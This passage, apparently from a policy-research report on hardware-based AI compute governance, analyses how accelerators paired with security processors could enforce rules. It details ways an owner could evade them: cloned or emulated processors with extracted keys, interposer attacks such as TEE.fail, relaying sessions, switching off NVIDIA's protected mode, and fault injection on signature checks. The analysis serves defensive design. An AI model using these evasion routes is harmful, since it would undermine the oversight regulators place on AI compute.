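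Forgery could undermine rules as well as corrupt data. Petrie and Aarne propose counting the operations used to produce a model by having each node attach a log of past computation to the data it sends. An attacker who controlled B could send C the results of unrecorded work under A's name, with an old copy of A's log attached. C would undercount the computation that produced its own results.

The periodic signatures that Petrie and Aarne suggest would expose the forgery, because B does not have A's private key. C would compare A's signed hash (a short fingerprint of the data) with the data it received.

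The interval between signatures determines how much forged data C might accept before the next check. At the H100's full NVLink rate of 900 GB/s, one signature a second would leave up to 900 GB unchecked at any time. More frequent signatures reduce this amount but use more of the processor's time. For a rule about total computation, a one-second delay is harmless if C withholds its final certificate until the last signature arrives. The delay is more serious if a forged message contains a command that C carries out immediately. Commands could use a separate key for each pair of nodes, while bulk data kept the shared key, which requires less computation.

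### Who should control the root key

An accelerator accepts commands only from processors that the root authority has approved, so whoever holds the authority's private key could approve a processor that enforces no rules, or refuse to approve any. The manufacturer is the easiest choice to hold the key because it already runs the necessary systems. NVIDIA's certificate chains for switch trays run from a company root to an authority at each manufacturing facility. NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else for the external roots of trust in its systems (NVIDIA, 2026).

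NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card is more open. It keeps its factory certificates in one slot and lets customers install their own in others, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The Open Compute Project's draft, whose contributors include employees of NVIDIA, AMD and Google, would likewise let several organisations certify the same device. They would have to trust the manufacturer only when they issued their certificates, so a later theft of the manufacturer's root key would not affect devices already in use. Although these certificates help outsiders verify the device, they do not give it a new authority for checking the identity of outsiders.

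A manufacturer's root key would be a weak basis for an international agreement. A government that distrusts NVIDIA, or thinks the United States could give the company secret orders, would have no reason to believe that NVIDIA had approved only trustworthy processors. Giving the key to one government instead would create the same problem, and would also let that government shut down other countries' accelerators.

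Requiring signatures from several parties is safer. The accelerator would store the public key of each party, count each valid signer once and accept an approval that had at least *k* signatures out of *n*. With five parties, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
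| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie focus on requiring every member of a small group of major states to sign changes to flexHEG's rules. Otherwise, a majority could agree on rules that slow the chips or models used mainly by one rival. But with this requirement, the state most tolerant of risk can block any new restriction. A state that had secretly broken its own restrictions could also refuse to sign changes and leave everyone else bound by the old rules.

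Different pairing decisions can have different approval thresholds. Certifying a new processor design should require all or nearly all of the parties, because a bad design could free every accelerator that accepts it. Replacing a failed processor with another of a certified design could require just one signature. If replacements needed unanimity, any state could gradually disable its rivals' data centres by refusing to approve them. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for operating licences, where a licence from any one of several major states would be enough.

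A domestic scheme could be simpler. Requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and a regulator would prevent either from approving a processor alone, without the delays of an international body. Under either scheme, if the manufacturer can install firmware that skips the pairing check, it can bypass the root authority, however many signatures an approval requires.

### Signatures for long-lived chips

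A sufficiently large quantum computer could break most current public-key methods, including the elliptic-curve exchange described earlier, by calculating the private key from the public one. An owner with access to one could sign as the security processor or the root authority and pair accelerators at will. AES with 256-bit keys is much less vulnerable, but it does not help if the owner can get an accelerator to accept a new key.

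Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for flexHEG updates and note that AI might speed up progress in quantum computing. Chips may stay in use for many years, and nobody can change a root key or start-up code fixed in the silicon. Later firmware could add a better signature method for sessions. But if the start-up code still used the old method to check firmware, an attacker who broke that method could forge a signature on firmware with no pairing check. The quantum-resistant check therefore has to be in the chip from the start.

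Quantum-resistant signatures are larger, typically a few kilobytes instead of about 100 bytes, but this hardly matters for a check that runs once per session. It matters more that the newer methods have had less scrutiny, so someone may find a flaw after the chips have shipped. Accelerators could require both a conventional and a quantum-resistant signature, so an attacker would have to break both methods. The key exchange and the public-key encryption in flexHEG's fifth step need the same upgrade, because an attacker who can recover a session key from recorded messages can take over the link without forging a signature.

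## Counterfeit, cloned and remotely connected processors

With pairing, the accelerator checks the security processor's signature before loading any session keys. A valid signature shows that whoever took part in the exchange had a certified identity key. It does not show that the key is still inside the chip the root authority certified, or that this chip is near the accelerator, and an owner could exploit either gap.

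| What the owner connects | What the owner must obtain | What can stop it | What one success unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit: a chip with no valid identity key | A false certificate, from a corrupt insider or a stolen root key | The accelerator's certificate and signature check | Every accelerator that trusts that root |
| Clone: a second chip with a copied key | One processor's identity key and a chip to hold it | Revoking the key, once someone notices the theft | One board if each accelerator accepts only its own processor, otherwise the fleet |
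| Emulator: software with an extracted key | One processor's identity key | The same as for a clone | The same as for a clone |
| Genuine processor serving the wrong accelerators | A connection to the processor | The processor's list of permitted accelerators, and a limit on response time | As many boards as the processor will serve |

Counterfeit processors are the easiest to stop. They can match the genuine chip's appearance and firmware, but they cannot sign the accelerator's random number without a certified key. Clones and emulators pass this check because the accelerator receives only their messages, which are correct.

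Emulators are cheaper to deploy in large numbers than clones. If 10,000 accelerators each started one session a day, the software would have to sign about once every nine seconds, which any server can do. Re-encryption doesn't prevent this, because the emulator can agree on K₂ with the accelerator and pass the key to the host, which then encrypts data for the accelerator without any inspection.

An owner can misuse a genuine processor without stealing a key. In the keys-only arrangement, the processor exchanges only a few kilobytes to start a session, which the owner can relay over the internet. A processor in an approved data centre could then start sessions for accelerators in another country. The processor would still apply its own rules, so the owner would mainly escape limits on where accelerators are or who may have them. If the processor instead re-encrypts traffic, the connection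 has to carry all of the accelerator's data, which makes a distant processor slow and hard to hide.

### How CPU keys fared in 2025

The best public evidence on whether an owner can extract an identity key comes from CPUs that support confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects part of a program from the rest of the machine, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. All three encrypt what the CPU writes to its memory modules, and the machine uses a key it holds to sign attestation reports for remote customers.

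In autumn 2025, two teams published three attacks on these systems. Each used an interposer, here a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Targets | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel, and false attestation on AMD |
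| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and a signing key from software in a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 | False TDX attestation, and interference with protected virtual machines on both platforms |

According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an extracted key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", which is the emulator case. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, falsified AMD's attestation without extracting the key, according to Keysight (2025).

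The WireTap team then extended its work to newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They extracted the Intel key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so current firmware did not prevent this. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Accelerators may stay in use for years, so a scheme that relies on attacks being expensive could fail while its chips are still working.

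Chuang and colleagues describe a narrower result for AMD, in which TEE.fail extracted a key from encryption software inside a virtual machine. The timeline at Unmitigated Risk instead lists AMD's attestation keys among those that TEE.fail extracted.

TEE.fail also affected GPU attestation, although nobody extracted a key from a GPU. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running applications without protection. The signature was valid, but the customer had no reliable evidence that the GPU that signed was doing the work.

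### What the vendors claim to protect

Intel classes physical attacks of this kind as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, responding to a group that includes members of the Battering RAM team. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing CPUs.

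NVIDIA's position is less clear. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists protection against interposers on PCIe and memory connections as a goal, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives opening the GPU's package as an example of an excluded attack. In its publicity, NVIDIA goes further and claims protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers" (quoted in Wombatech, 2025).

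These exclusions are a serious problem for governance, where the data centre's guards work for the adversary.

### How far this applies to a security processor

All four attacks reached data that the CPU kept in external memory. A security processor that used its identity key only in on-chip memory would not be exposed in this way. The simplest security processors could probably do this. It might be harder for the guarantee processor in flexHEG, because checking an accelerator's calculations could take more memory than fits on the chip. That processor would then need a separate block that handles keys and never writes them to external memory.

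Keeping the key on the chip does not always protect it. AMD's server CPUs have a small built-in security processor, and each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted this seed from first-generation SEV-SNP chips using software alone. They combined a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 with missing write protection on the fuses.

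AMD had designed the system to survive a break-in to old firmware. When the chip starts, it hashes the root seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result. The number of hashes depends on the firmware's security version:

value for version *v* = root seed hashed (255 − *v*) times

Firmware version 20 receives the seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 receives it hashed 234 times. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks version 20 cannot calculate the value for version 21. But an attacker with the root seed can calculate every value and sign reports as any version. Security processors whose identity keys depend on their firmware would share this weakness. If the root secret leaked, revoking old firmware would not help, and the authority would have to revoke the chip.

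An owner may not need to extract a key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, caused a genuine Intel system to sign a false description of a virtual machine. They needed only brief physical access to install their device, which ran at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes forging AMD's reports with software alone. If an owner could deceive a security processor in a similar way, it might approve a forbidden session with a key that never left the chip, and looking for stolen keys would not reveal this.

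Vendors can fix some of these flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considered the attack out of scope but still issued updates for the flaw.

### One stolen key and 10,000 boards

The damage from an extracted key depends on how many accelerators accept it. Suppose an owner has 10,000 boards, each with one accelerator and one security processor. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. If extracting a security processor's key took equally long, the designs would compare as follows:

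| Design | Keys needed to free all 10,000 boards | Working time | Response to one known theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All processors share one secret | 1 | 15 minutes | Replace the secret in every processor |
| Each processor has its own key, and accelerators accept any certified processor | 1 | 15 minutes | Tell every accelerator to reject one key |
| Each processor has its own key, and each accelerator accepts only its own processor | 10,000 | 2,500 hours | Pair one accelerator with a new processor |

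Chuang and colleagues showed the danger of a shared secret on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose participants all hold the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a private key from one participant's machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

Giving each processor its own key does not help by itself, because an emulator can present the same stolen key to every accelerator. It makes revocation easier, but the owner has the use of all 10,000 boards until someone notices. The real improvement comes from binding each accelerator to one processor, so that the owner's cost becomes

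cost of developing the attack + 10,000 × cost of extracting one key.

Even individual pairing may not be enough, because it works well only if extracting each key stays slow after the attacker has perfected the method. Ten technicians working eight hours a day would finish 2,500 hours of work in about a month. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and at that speed the same team would finish in less than a week. If each key instead took a specialist one week in a laboratory, 100 specialists would need about two years.

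### Keeping the key inside the chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure slows key extraction by erasing the key when someone breaks in. One drawback is that a false alarm also erases the key. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 100 years on average, an owner of 10,000 boards would still lose the use of about two boards a week, each until someone re-paired it.

An enclosure around the processor and its memory would make the four memory attacks much harder. It would not stop the software attack by Shen and Qin, which does not require opening the hardware.

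A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key by calculating it from tiny manufacturing differences in the chip each time the chip starts. This protects a chip that is switched off, because an attacker who examines its fuses finds no key. The measurements vary slightly with temperature and age, so the chip needs error correction to get the same key each time. The Ritual engineer describes one project to build such a signing chip as a four-year programme.

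A PUF would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the chip still has to reconstruct the key to use it, and Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation. A PUF is more useful against copying at the factory, since the manufacturer never has to see a key that the chip generates itself. With fused keys, outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's procedures. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys all copies of the H100's private identity keys during manufacture.

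### Revoking keys and counting sessions

Once the root authority learns of a stolen key, it can add the key to a revocation list. But the accelerator usually has no network connection of its own, so the owner delivers the list and could keep supplying an old one. Nertney acknowledges a similar problem for customers who verify GPUs offline with stale revocation data.

The accelerator could solve this by sending the authority a fresh random number and starting only after it receives a signed reply containing that number and the processor's current status. An outage at the authority would then stop new sessions everywhere. Revocation also doesn't protect against a theft that nobody has discovered.

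Counting simultaneous sessions could reveal such a theft. If the authority approves each session and records which accelerator it is for, it can see when one key is in use on two boards at once. It would immediately notice an owner who used one key for all 10,000 boards. This works only if accelerators refuse sessions the authority hasn't approved, because otherwise the owner would run the clone without contacting the authority. As with cluster approval, the authority also gets a record of all use.

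To detect clones, the approval servers would have to share their records. To prevent replays, NVIDIA's attestation service, as Nertney described it in 2023, stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same device, but only if the repeat reaches the same server. A clone detector with the same limitation would miss two copies that contacted different servers.

Counting how many times a key appears won't reveal a clone if the owner switches off the genuine processor and uses only the clone. The authority could add a token that changes at every approval, which would let it detect an owner who alternated between the two. But if the owner copied the key and the latest token and never used the original again, the records would still look normal.

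### Limits on response time

Neither counting nor attestation reveals that a genuine processor is far from its accelerator. Attestation identifies a chip and its software, but not their location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that combine valid evidence from several machines so that it appears to come from one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and that none prevented a relay to another machine.

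A security processor can keep a list of the accelerators it may serve and check their identity keys. This stops the owner from adding unlisted accelerators, but not from moving a listed one abroad and connecting it over the internet. The accelerator can detect that by timing the processor's reply:

maximum distance = signal speed × (measured time − processing time) / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a processor 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to each round trip. A simple timer would detect this delay at almost no cost. It would be much less precise over short distances, because the time a chip takes to produce a signature varies, and an uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds corresponds to 10 kilometres of fibre.

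A more precise method replaces the signature with a rapid exchange of single bits. The two chips first use a shared secret to prepare two lists of random bits. In each round, the accelerator asks for the next bit from one list or the other, and the processor replies immediately. A relay can ask the distant processor in advance, but it has to guess which list the accelerator will choose. It guesses correctly half the time, and otherwise has an even chance of sending the right bit anyway, so it passes each round with probability 3/4. The chance of passing 64 rounds is

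(3/4)⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 100 million.

Even with this method, distinguishing between boards a metre apart would require timing to about 10 nanoseconds and special circuits in both chips. The accelerator would also need a clock that the owner could not slow down.

Response-time limits don't help against an emulator, which can run on a server beside the accelerator. They also don't reveal whether the owner has shipped the whole board to another country, because the two chips stay close together and the reply arrives as quickly as before.

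### Inspection and registered sites

After the 2025 attacks, blockchain networks that had relied on attestation alone began to restrict which machines could join. Chuang and colleagues describe checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only listed CPUs in places known to be secure. Rezabek and colleagues tie a CPU's attestation to a second security chip in the same server, with a certificate from the cloud provider. They assume that the provider values its reputation too much to attack its own machines. An accelerator's owner may have more to gain from cheating, so in a governance scheme an inspector would have to certify the location instead.

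Inspection is labour-intensive. The Ritual engineer notes that the Proof of Cloud project, which sends human witnesses to verify individual CPUs, cannot scale in its present form. At ten minutes a board, checking 10,000 boards would take one inspector about 208 working days. Sampling is quicker. If 1% of the boards had false processors, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such board about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to about 26%.

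Inspectors may also find nothing wrong with a board in the sample, because an owner can remove an interposer after extracting a key, and the genuine processor may still be in place and working. A better test might be to have the accelerator keep a signed log of every session it has run, which inspectors could compare with the genuine processor's log. A session that appears only in the accelerator's log would point to a clone or an emulator. This test works only if the owner cannot alter the accelerator's log, which the accelerator's firmware would have to write and protect.

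## The accelerator's firmware as the real point of enforcement

A trustworthy session log depends on the accelerator's firmware, as do most of the other protections described so far, including the refusal of plaintext and the check on the security processor's certificate. This weakens one of flexHEG's main attractions, which is that the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock can do this in Petrie and Aarne's design because a secure enclosure blocks every other route into the accelerator. If encryption has to block those routes instead, enforcement depends on the accelerator's firmware, and the accelerator can no longer be treated as a black box.

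### The black-box claim and its limits

The argument has five steps:

1. The interlock controls the accelerator only if every usable route into it passes through the interlock.
2. An owner with physical access can build another route unless something prevents it.
3. If the enclosure doesn't prevent it, the accelerator has to reject whatever arrives by the new route.
4. The accelerator's own firmware and circuits do the rejecting.
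5. Anyone who relies on this rejection therefore has to trust those parts.

A defender of the black box could keep the enclosure and use encryption as a second barrier. This barrier adds proportionally less to the cost of an attack as the number of accelerators grows if the owner must open each enclosure separately but can reuse one way around the accelerator's refusal. Suppose opening each enclosure costs $1,000 and finding the reusable workaround costs $5 million. For 10,000 accelerators, the second barrier raises the owner's total cost from $10 million to $15 million. For a million accelerators, it adds only 0.5% to a cost of $1 billion.

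The security processor could instead control something else the accelerator needs, such as power, which Petrie and colleagues mention throttling as a way to enforce rules. But an owner who can rewire the data connections can probably connect another power supply too. A fresh session key is harder to replace, but the accelerator needs one only if its maker designed it to require one.

Outsiders could also test the accelerator without opening it, by sending it plaintext and checking that it does no work. This would catch an honest mistake but probably not a deliberate backdoor. If a secret 64-bit code unlocked the chip, trying every code at a billion a second would take

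2⁶⁴ / 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 585 years.

The best reply is probably that outsiders don't have to trust the whole chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest building an accelerator's internal security processor as a dedicated block whose design the maker could publish for audit. A maker could do the same with the block that refuses plaintext. Auditors would still have to see enough of the surrounding layout to confirm that no connection bypasses the block.

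In 2024 Petrie and colleagues left open the question of how far to trust the accelerator. They asked whether the security processor should recompute some of the accelerator's steps at random. These checks could expose false results, but they would not reveal that an accelerator was working for a different host.

How much the loss of the black box matters depends on whether the regulator trusts the accelerator's designer. A regulator that trusts NVIDIA and only wants to restrict its customers may lose little, but a government that distrusts NVIDIA loses much of the benefit of an auditable external chip. Google is a difficult case for any regulator because it designs its own TPUs and trains its models on them. If Google also signed the firmware, it would control the code meant to restrict it.

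### How an H100 checks its firmware

A modern GPU contains many small processors besides its arithmetic units. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 of them. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how three of these processors start up and protect an H100: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

1. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon, checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip checks the firmware too.
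2. The driver on the host places the GSP's firmware in ordinary memory and tells the FSP where to find it. The FSP copies a small loader from there and checks its signature.
3. The loader copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
4. The GSP, which manages the GPU, agrees on session keys with the driver.

SEC2 checks signed commands and wipes memory between users. It probably also switches on the protected mode and produces attestation reports. According to an NVIDIA engineer, the GSP starts SEC2, but the exact sequence is hidden inside the chip.

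Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, so the owner can choose which firmware files to supply, but the GPU runs only files that NVIDIA has signed.

An older release also has a valid signature, even if it contains a known flaw. Rollback protection, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, adds a second test:

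run the firmware only if its signature is valid and its version > the stored minimum

A chip can keep the minimum in one-time fuses. Because nobody can restore a blown fuse, the minimum can rise but never fall.

An encrypted-only accelerator would need this protection as much as it needs the signature check. If NVIDIA had ever signed firmware that accepted plaintext on the same chip, the owner could reinstall it. The GSP's main firmware is also a poor place to implement the refusal of plaintext, because it can change with each driver release and auditors would have to check every new version. The boot ROM never changes, so auditors would have to examine it only once per chip design, but the maker could not fix a mistake in it.

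### What the protected mode already blocks

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode already has much of what is needed to refuse plaintext from the host. It reserves most of the GPU's memory as a protected region, and a firewall on the PCIe connection stops the host from reading or writing this region directly. Data from the host has to pass through the GSP, SEC2 or one of the copy engines (circuits that move data in and out of the GPU). The component that receives the data decrypts or authenticates it before placing it in the protected region. Once a computing unit has used the protected region, the hardware prevents it from using any other memory.

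The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations through which the host configures the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
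| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In protected mode, 1,042 locations still returned values. Some of them support routine management of the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what each one does. A location that reads as zero may be hidden or may not exist. Gu and colleagues tested only reading, the main concern when someone wants to steal data. Writing matters more for a governance scheme, because an owner who could write to the right register might be able to start a program.

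### Who can switch the protection off

In confidential computing, the customer enforces the protected mode. If the operator switches it off, attestation fails and a careful customer withholds their data, so the operator has a commercial reason to leave it on.

In a governance scheme, the owner may be running its own models on its own data. A failed attestation then has no consequence for the owner, who can remove the restriction by switching the mode off. The accelerator therefore has to enforce the restriction even against the machine's administrator, which confidential computing does not require.

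On current NVIDIA GPUs, the host's administrator can switch the protected mode off. The GPU can store the setting in a small attached memory chip, and a change takes effect at the next reset. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can reach the GPU's settings through software on the host or through the management controller. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list an administration tool, gpu_admin.py, among the components for enabling protected modes, with no condition on who may run it. The notes also include a GPU with the mode off as an ordinary configuration. Asad and Grunseid relied on the ability to switch the mode off when they measured the same eight GPUs with and without protection.

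Even when the mode is on, the driver enforces part of the refusal. It accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit. The attestation software can set this bit after its checks, but the user can also set it without any check. NVIDIA also offers a developer-tools mode in which the bit is on from the start. A GPU in this mode fails attestation but still accepts work.

An encrypted-only accelerator would need a setting that its owner could not change. The safest choice is to build no plaintext mode into the chip. A maker that wanted to sell one design in both restricted and unrestricted versions could record the version in fuses at the factory. A single fuse would be unreliable, because one misread bit could make a restricted chip behave as an unrestricted one. A pattern of 32 fuses would be more robust, provided that the chip treated every unexpected pattern as "encrypted only". The unrestricted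 pattern should also require some fuses to be intact that are blown in the restricted pattern, so that the owner could never unrestrict a chip by blowing more fuses.

### What outsiders could inspect

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its main driver, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University could add monitoring to it. But the firmware inside the GPU is closed, so they could observe only the messages going into and out of it.

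Some basic facts remain uncertain as a result, including which processor sets up the protected mode and produces attestations. It is the FSP according to a talk from NVIDIA, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, because a customer has to trust both processors anyway. It would matter for a governance audit, because an inspector has to know which processor's code contains the refusal. The processor responsible may also change between generations. NVIDIA's driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP does this on the H100.

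Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the protected virtual machine and the GPU:

| Route | What they found | Possible use to an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands | The GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave queue positions and headers readable and changeable | Reordering, repeating or omitting commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timing can reveal the size of large transfers | Little |
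| Reports of memory errors | A visible pointer shows when errors occur | Little |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | The queue that directs SEC2 to its commands has no protection | Redirecting SEC2 to other commands, though its signature check may block them |
| Memory wiping | Commands have signatures but are readable, and the "finished" signal has no protection | Faking the signal that wiping is complete |
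| Ordinary programs and their data | Closed software handles this route, so its security is unknown | Unknown |

None of these findings lets a host without session keys run a program. They could help an owner interfere with a session that the security processor had approved, much like the PCIe flaws published in December 2025. The last row is the most worrying for governance, because that route carries the programs and model weights that a scheme would want to control. The tests covered only one H100 at a time, so they did not examine the NVLink encryption in later GPUs.

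NVIDIA may have better evidence than it has published. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' small processors, which means proving mathematically that the code meets a specification. This would reassure outsiders only if they could see that the specification requires the code to refuse plaintext and could confirm that the chip runs the verified code.

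Attestation could help with the second task, since it reports measurements of the accelerator's firmware, which the security processor could check before issuing keys. But this check cannot force an accelerator to reject plaintext. An accelerator running firmware that allows plaintext doesn't need keys, so its owner can skip the check.

### Exactly which parts must work

Refusal depends on a fairly short list of parts:

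| Part | What it has to do | What the owner gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Run only approved firmware, and no outdated versions | Firmware without the refusal |
| Firmware signing key | Stay under the control of the authorised signers | Permissive firmware for every chip that accepts the key |
| Security firmware | Accept session keys only from a genuine security processor | The ability to supply its own keys |
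| PCIe and NVLink controllers | Let nothing useful through without a valid session key | A working plaintext link |
| Mode setting | Keep the chip in encrypted-only mode | A switch back to ordinary operation |
| Internal firewall and copy engines | Block other routes to memory and control registers | A way around the encrypted link |
| Random-number generator | Give each pairing exchange a new, unpredictable number | A chance to reuse old pairing messages |

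Debug and test ports could bypass several of these parts, so they need protection too. Any other small processor that can reach the GPU's memory should also be audited. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of the GSP as having "full access to everything in the GPU", so a flaw in its firmware could defeat the link controller even if the controller itself has no flaws.

The list does not include the arithmetic units, performance counters or compilers. The accelerator does not have to detect a training run or count its operations, because the security processor applies those rules.

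The main alternatives omit the external processor and have the accelerator restrict itself. Under licensing, the accelerator's firmware would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. Under metering, the firmware would measure how much work the accelerator had done and report it or stop at a limit.

| What the scheme relies on | Refusing plaintext | Licensing | Metering |
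|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and firmware signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption on every useful link | Yes | No | No |
| A clock or counter that the owner cannot reset | Only if keys expire | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate measurement of the work | No | No | Yes |
| New accelerator firmware for a new type of rule | Usually no | Usually yes | Usually yes |

All three schemes fail if the owner can run modified firmware, so moving the rules to an external processor doesn't remove the need to trust the accelerator maker's boot ROM and signing key. It does remove the need to trust the accelerator's measurements and its interpretation of the rules, but it requires every link controller to work correctly.

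Licensing may need fewer trusted parts if the rule is simple. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a device that stops working if it goes three months without a renewal. They intended the security processor to enforce this rule, but the accelerator's firmware could also do it, so the external processor may be unnecessary. Licensing also has weaknesses. For example, if the chip counts computing cycles instead of time, an owner could secretly leave it idle and save the allowance for later.

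### Faults in the signature check

An owner may be able to get past a signature check without breaking the cryptography. In a fault-injection attack, someone briefly disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage change or laser pulse, so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. The signature check usually ends in a yes-or-no decision, and if a fault changes that decision, the chip may run unapproved firmware.

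Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common type of physical attack on secure boot. It requires physical access and precise timing but not always expensive equipment. They cite a low-budget laser attack on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. That chip is far simpler than a GPU, so the example shows only that such attacks can be cheap.

The effect of a successful fault normally lasts until the next reset, when the chip checks its firmware again. The owner would have to repeat the attack on every accelerator at every restart, a serious burden in a large cluster. The consequences are worse if the unapproved firmware can extract a lasting secret or reveal a flaw that the owner can exploit on other chips without a physical attack.

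A common defence is to repeat important steps, in series or in parallel, and stop if the results differ. Suppose that each attempt takes 10 seconds and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating one check. If the checks fail independently, the average time to succeed is:

| Number of checks | Chance per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 116 days |
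| 3 | 1 in a billion | 317 years |

Real checks are rarely fully independent. One long disturbance may affect several of them, especially if they run the same code at predictable intervals. Designers can add random delays, write each check differently or run the checks on separate circuits. They can also add sensors that reset the chip when the voltage is abnormal.

Another defence is to lock the chip permanently after a fixed number of failures. With a single check and a limit of 10 attempts, the owner's chance of success on each chip is

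1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

An owner of 10,000 accelerators who tried this on all of them would free about 100 and lose the rest. With two independent checks, the owner would probably free none. But someone who broke into a data centre's computers could use the lock to destroy its accelerators by repeatedly sending them invalid firmware. Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger a tamper response maliciously at scale. To prevent this, the chip could count only failures that coincide with a physical disturbance, though its sensors might miss some attacks.

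### Building refusal into circuits

Firmware might implement the refusal as a single test: if the link is not encrypted, stop. A fault that skipped the test would then remove the refusal. A circuit can make this harder by passing everything that arrives through a decryption engine. If the owner sends plaintext, the engine combines it with an unknown keystream and produces noise:

plaintext ⊕ unknown keystream = noise

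Skipping a test does not help here, because the owner still doesn't have the key. But the authentication tag still matters during an approved session, because an owner who knows the plaintext can work out the keystream from the ciphertext, and could then change a command if a fault disabled the tag check.

The circuit also needs a safe starting state. If the key register contained all zeros after a reset, the owner would know the key and could encrypt commands with it. The chip should fill the register with random bits at each reset, or block the link until pairing is complete.

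Petrie and colleagues propose permanently disabling an accelerator by spreading thousands or millions of one-time memory bits through the chip and designing parts such as the multiplication circuits to stop working once the bits are set. Designers could adapt this into a reversible version that stops the chip from working only while the link lacks a valid key. Each computing unit could have its own circuit to check for the key, so a fault in one of these circuits would let only a small part of the chip run without it.

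Circuits would not replace all of the firmware. Something still has to decide whose session keys to load, which depends on another signature check that needs protection from faults. A mistake in a circuit is also permanent, whereas the maker can usually correct one in firmware. The best design is probably to have circuits refuse plaintext and leave more complicated tasks, such as reading certificates, to firmware.

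### Leaked keys and approved exceptions

A stolen signing key would be more damaging than a fault attack. Whoever held it could sign firmware that accepted plaintext, and that firmware would run on every accelerator that trusted the key, with almost no extra effort for each one. Pairing each accelerator with its own security processor would not help, because the new firmware could skip the pairing check.

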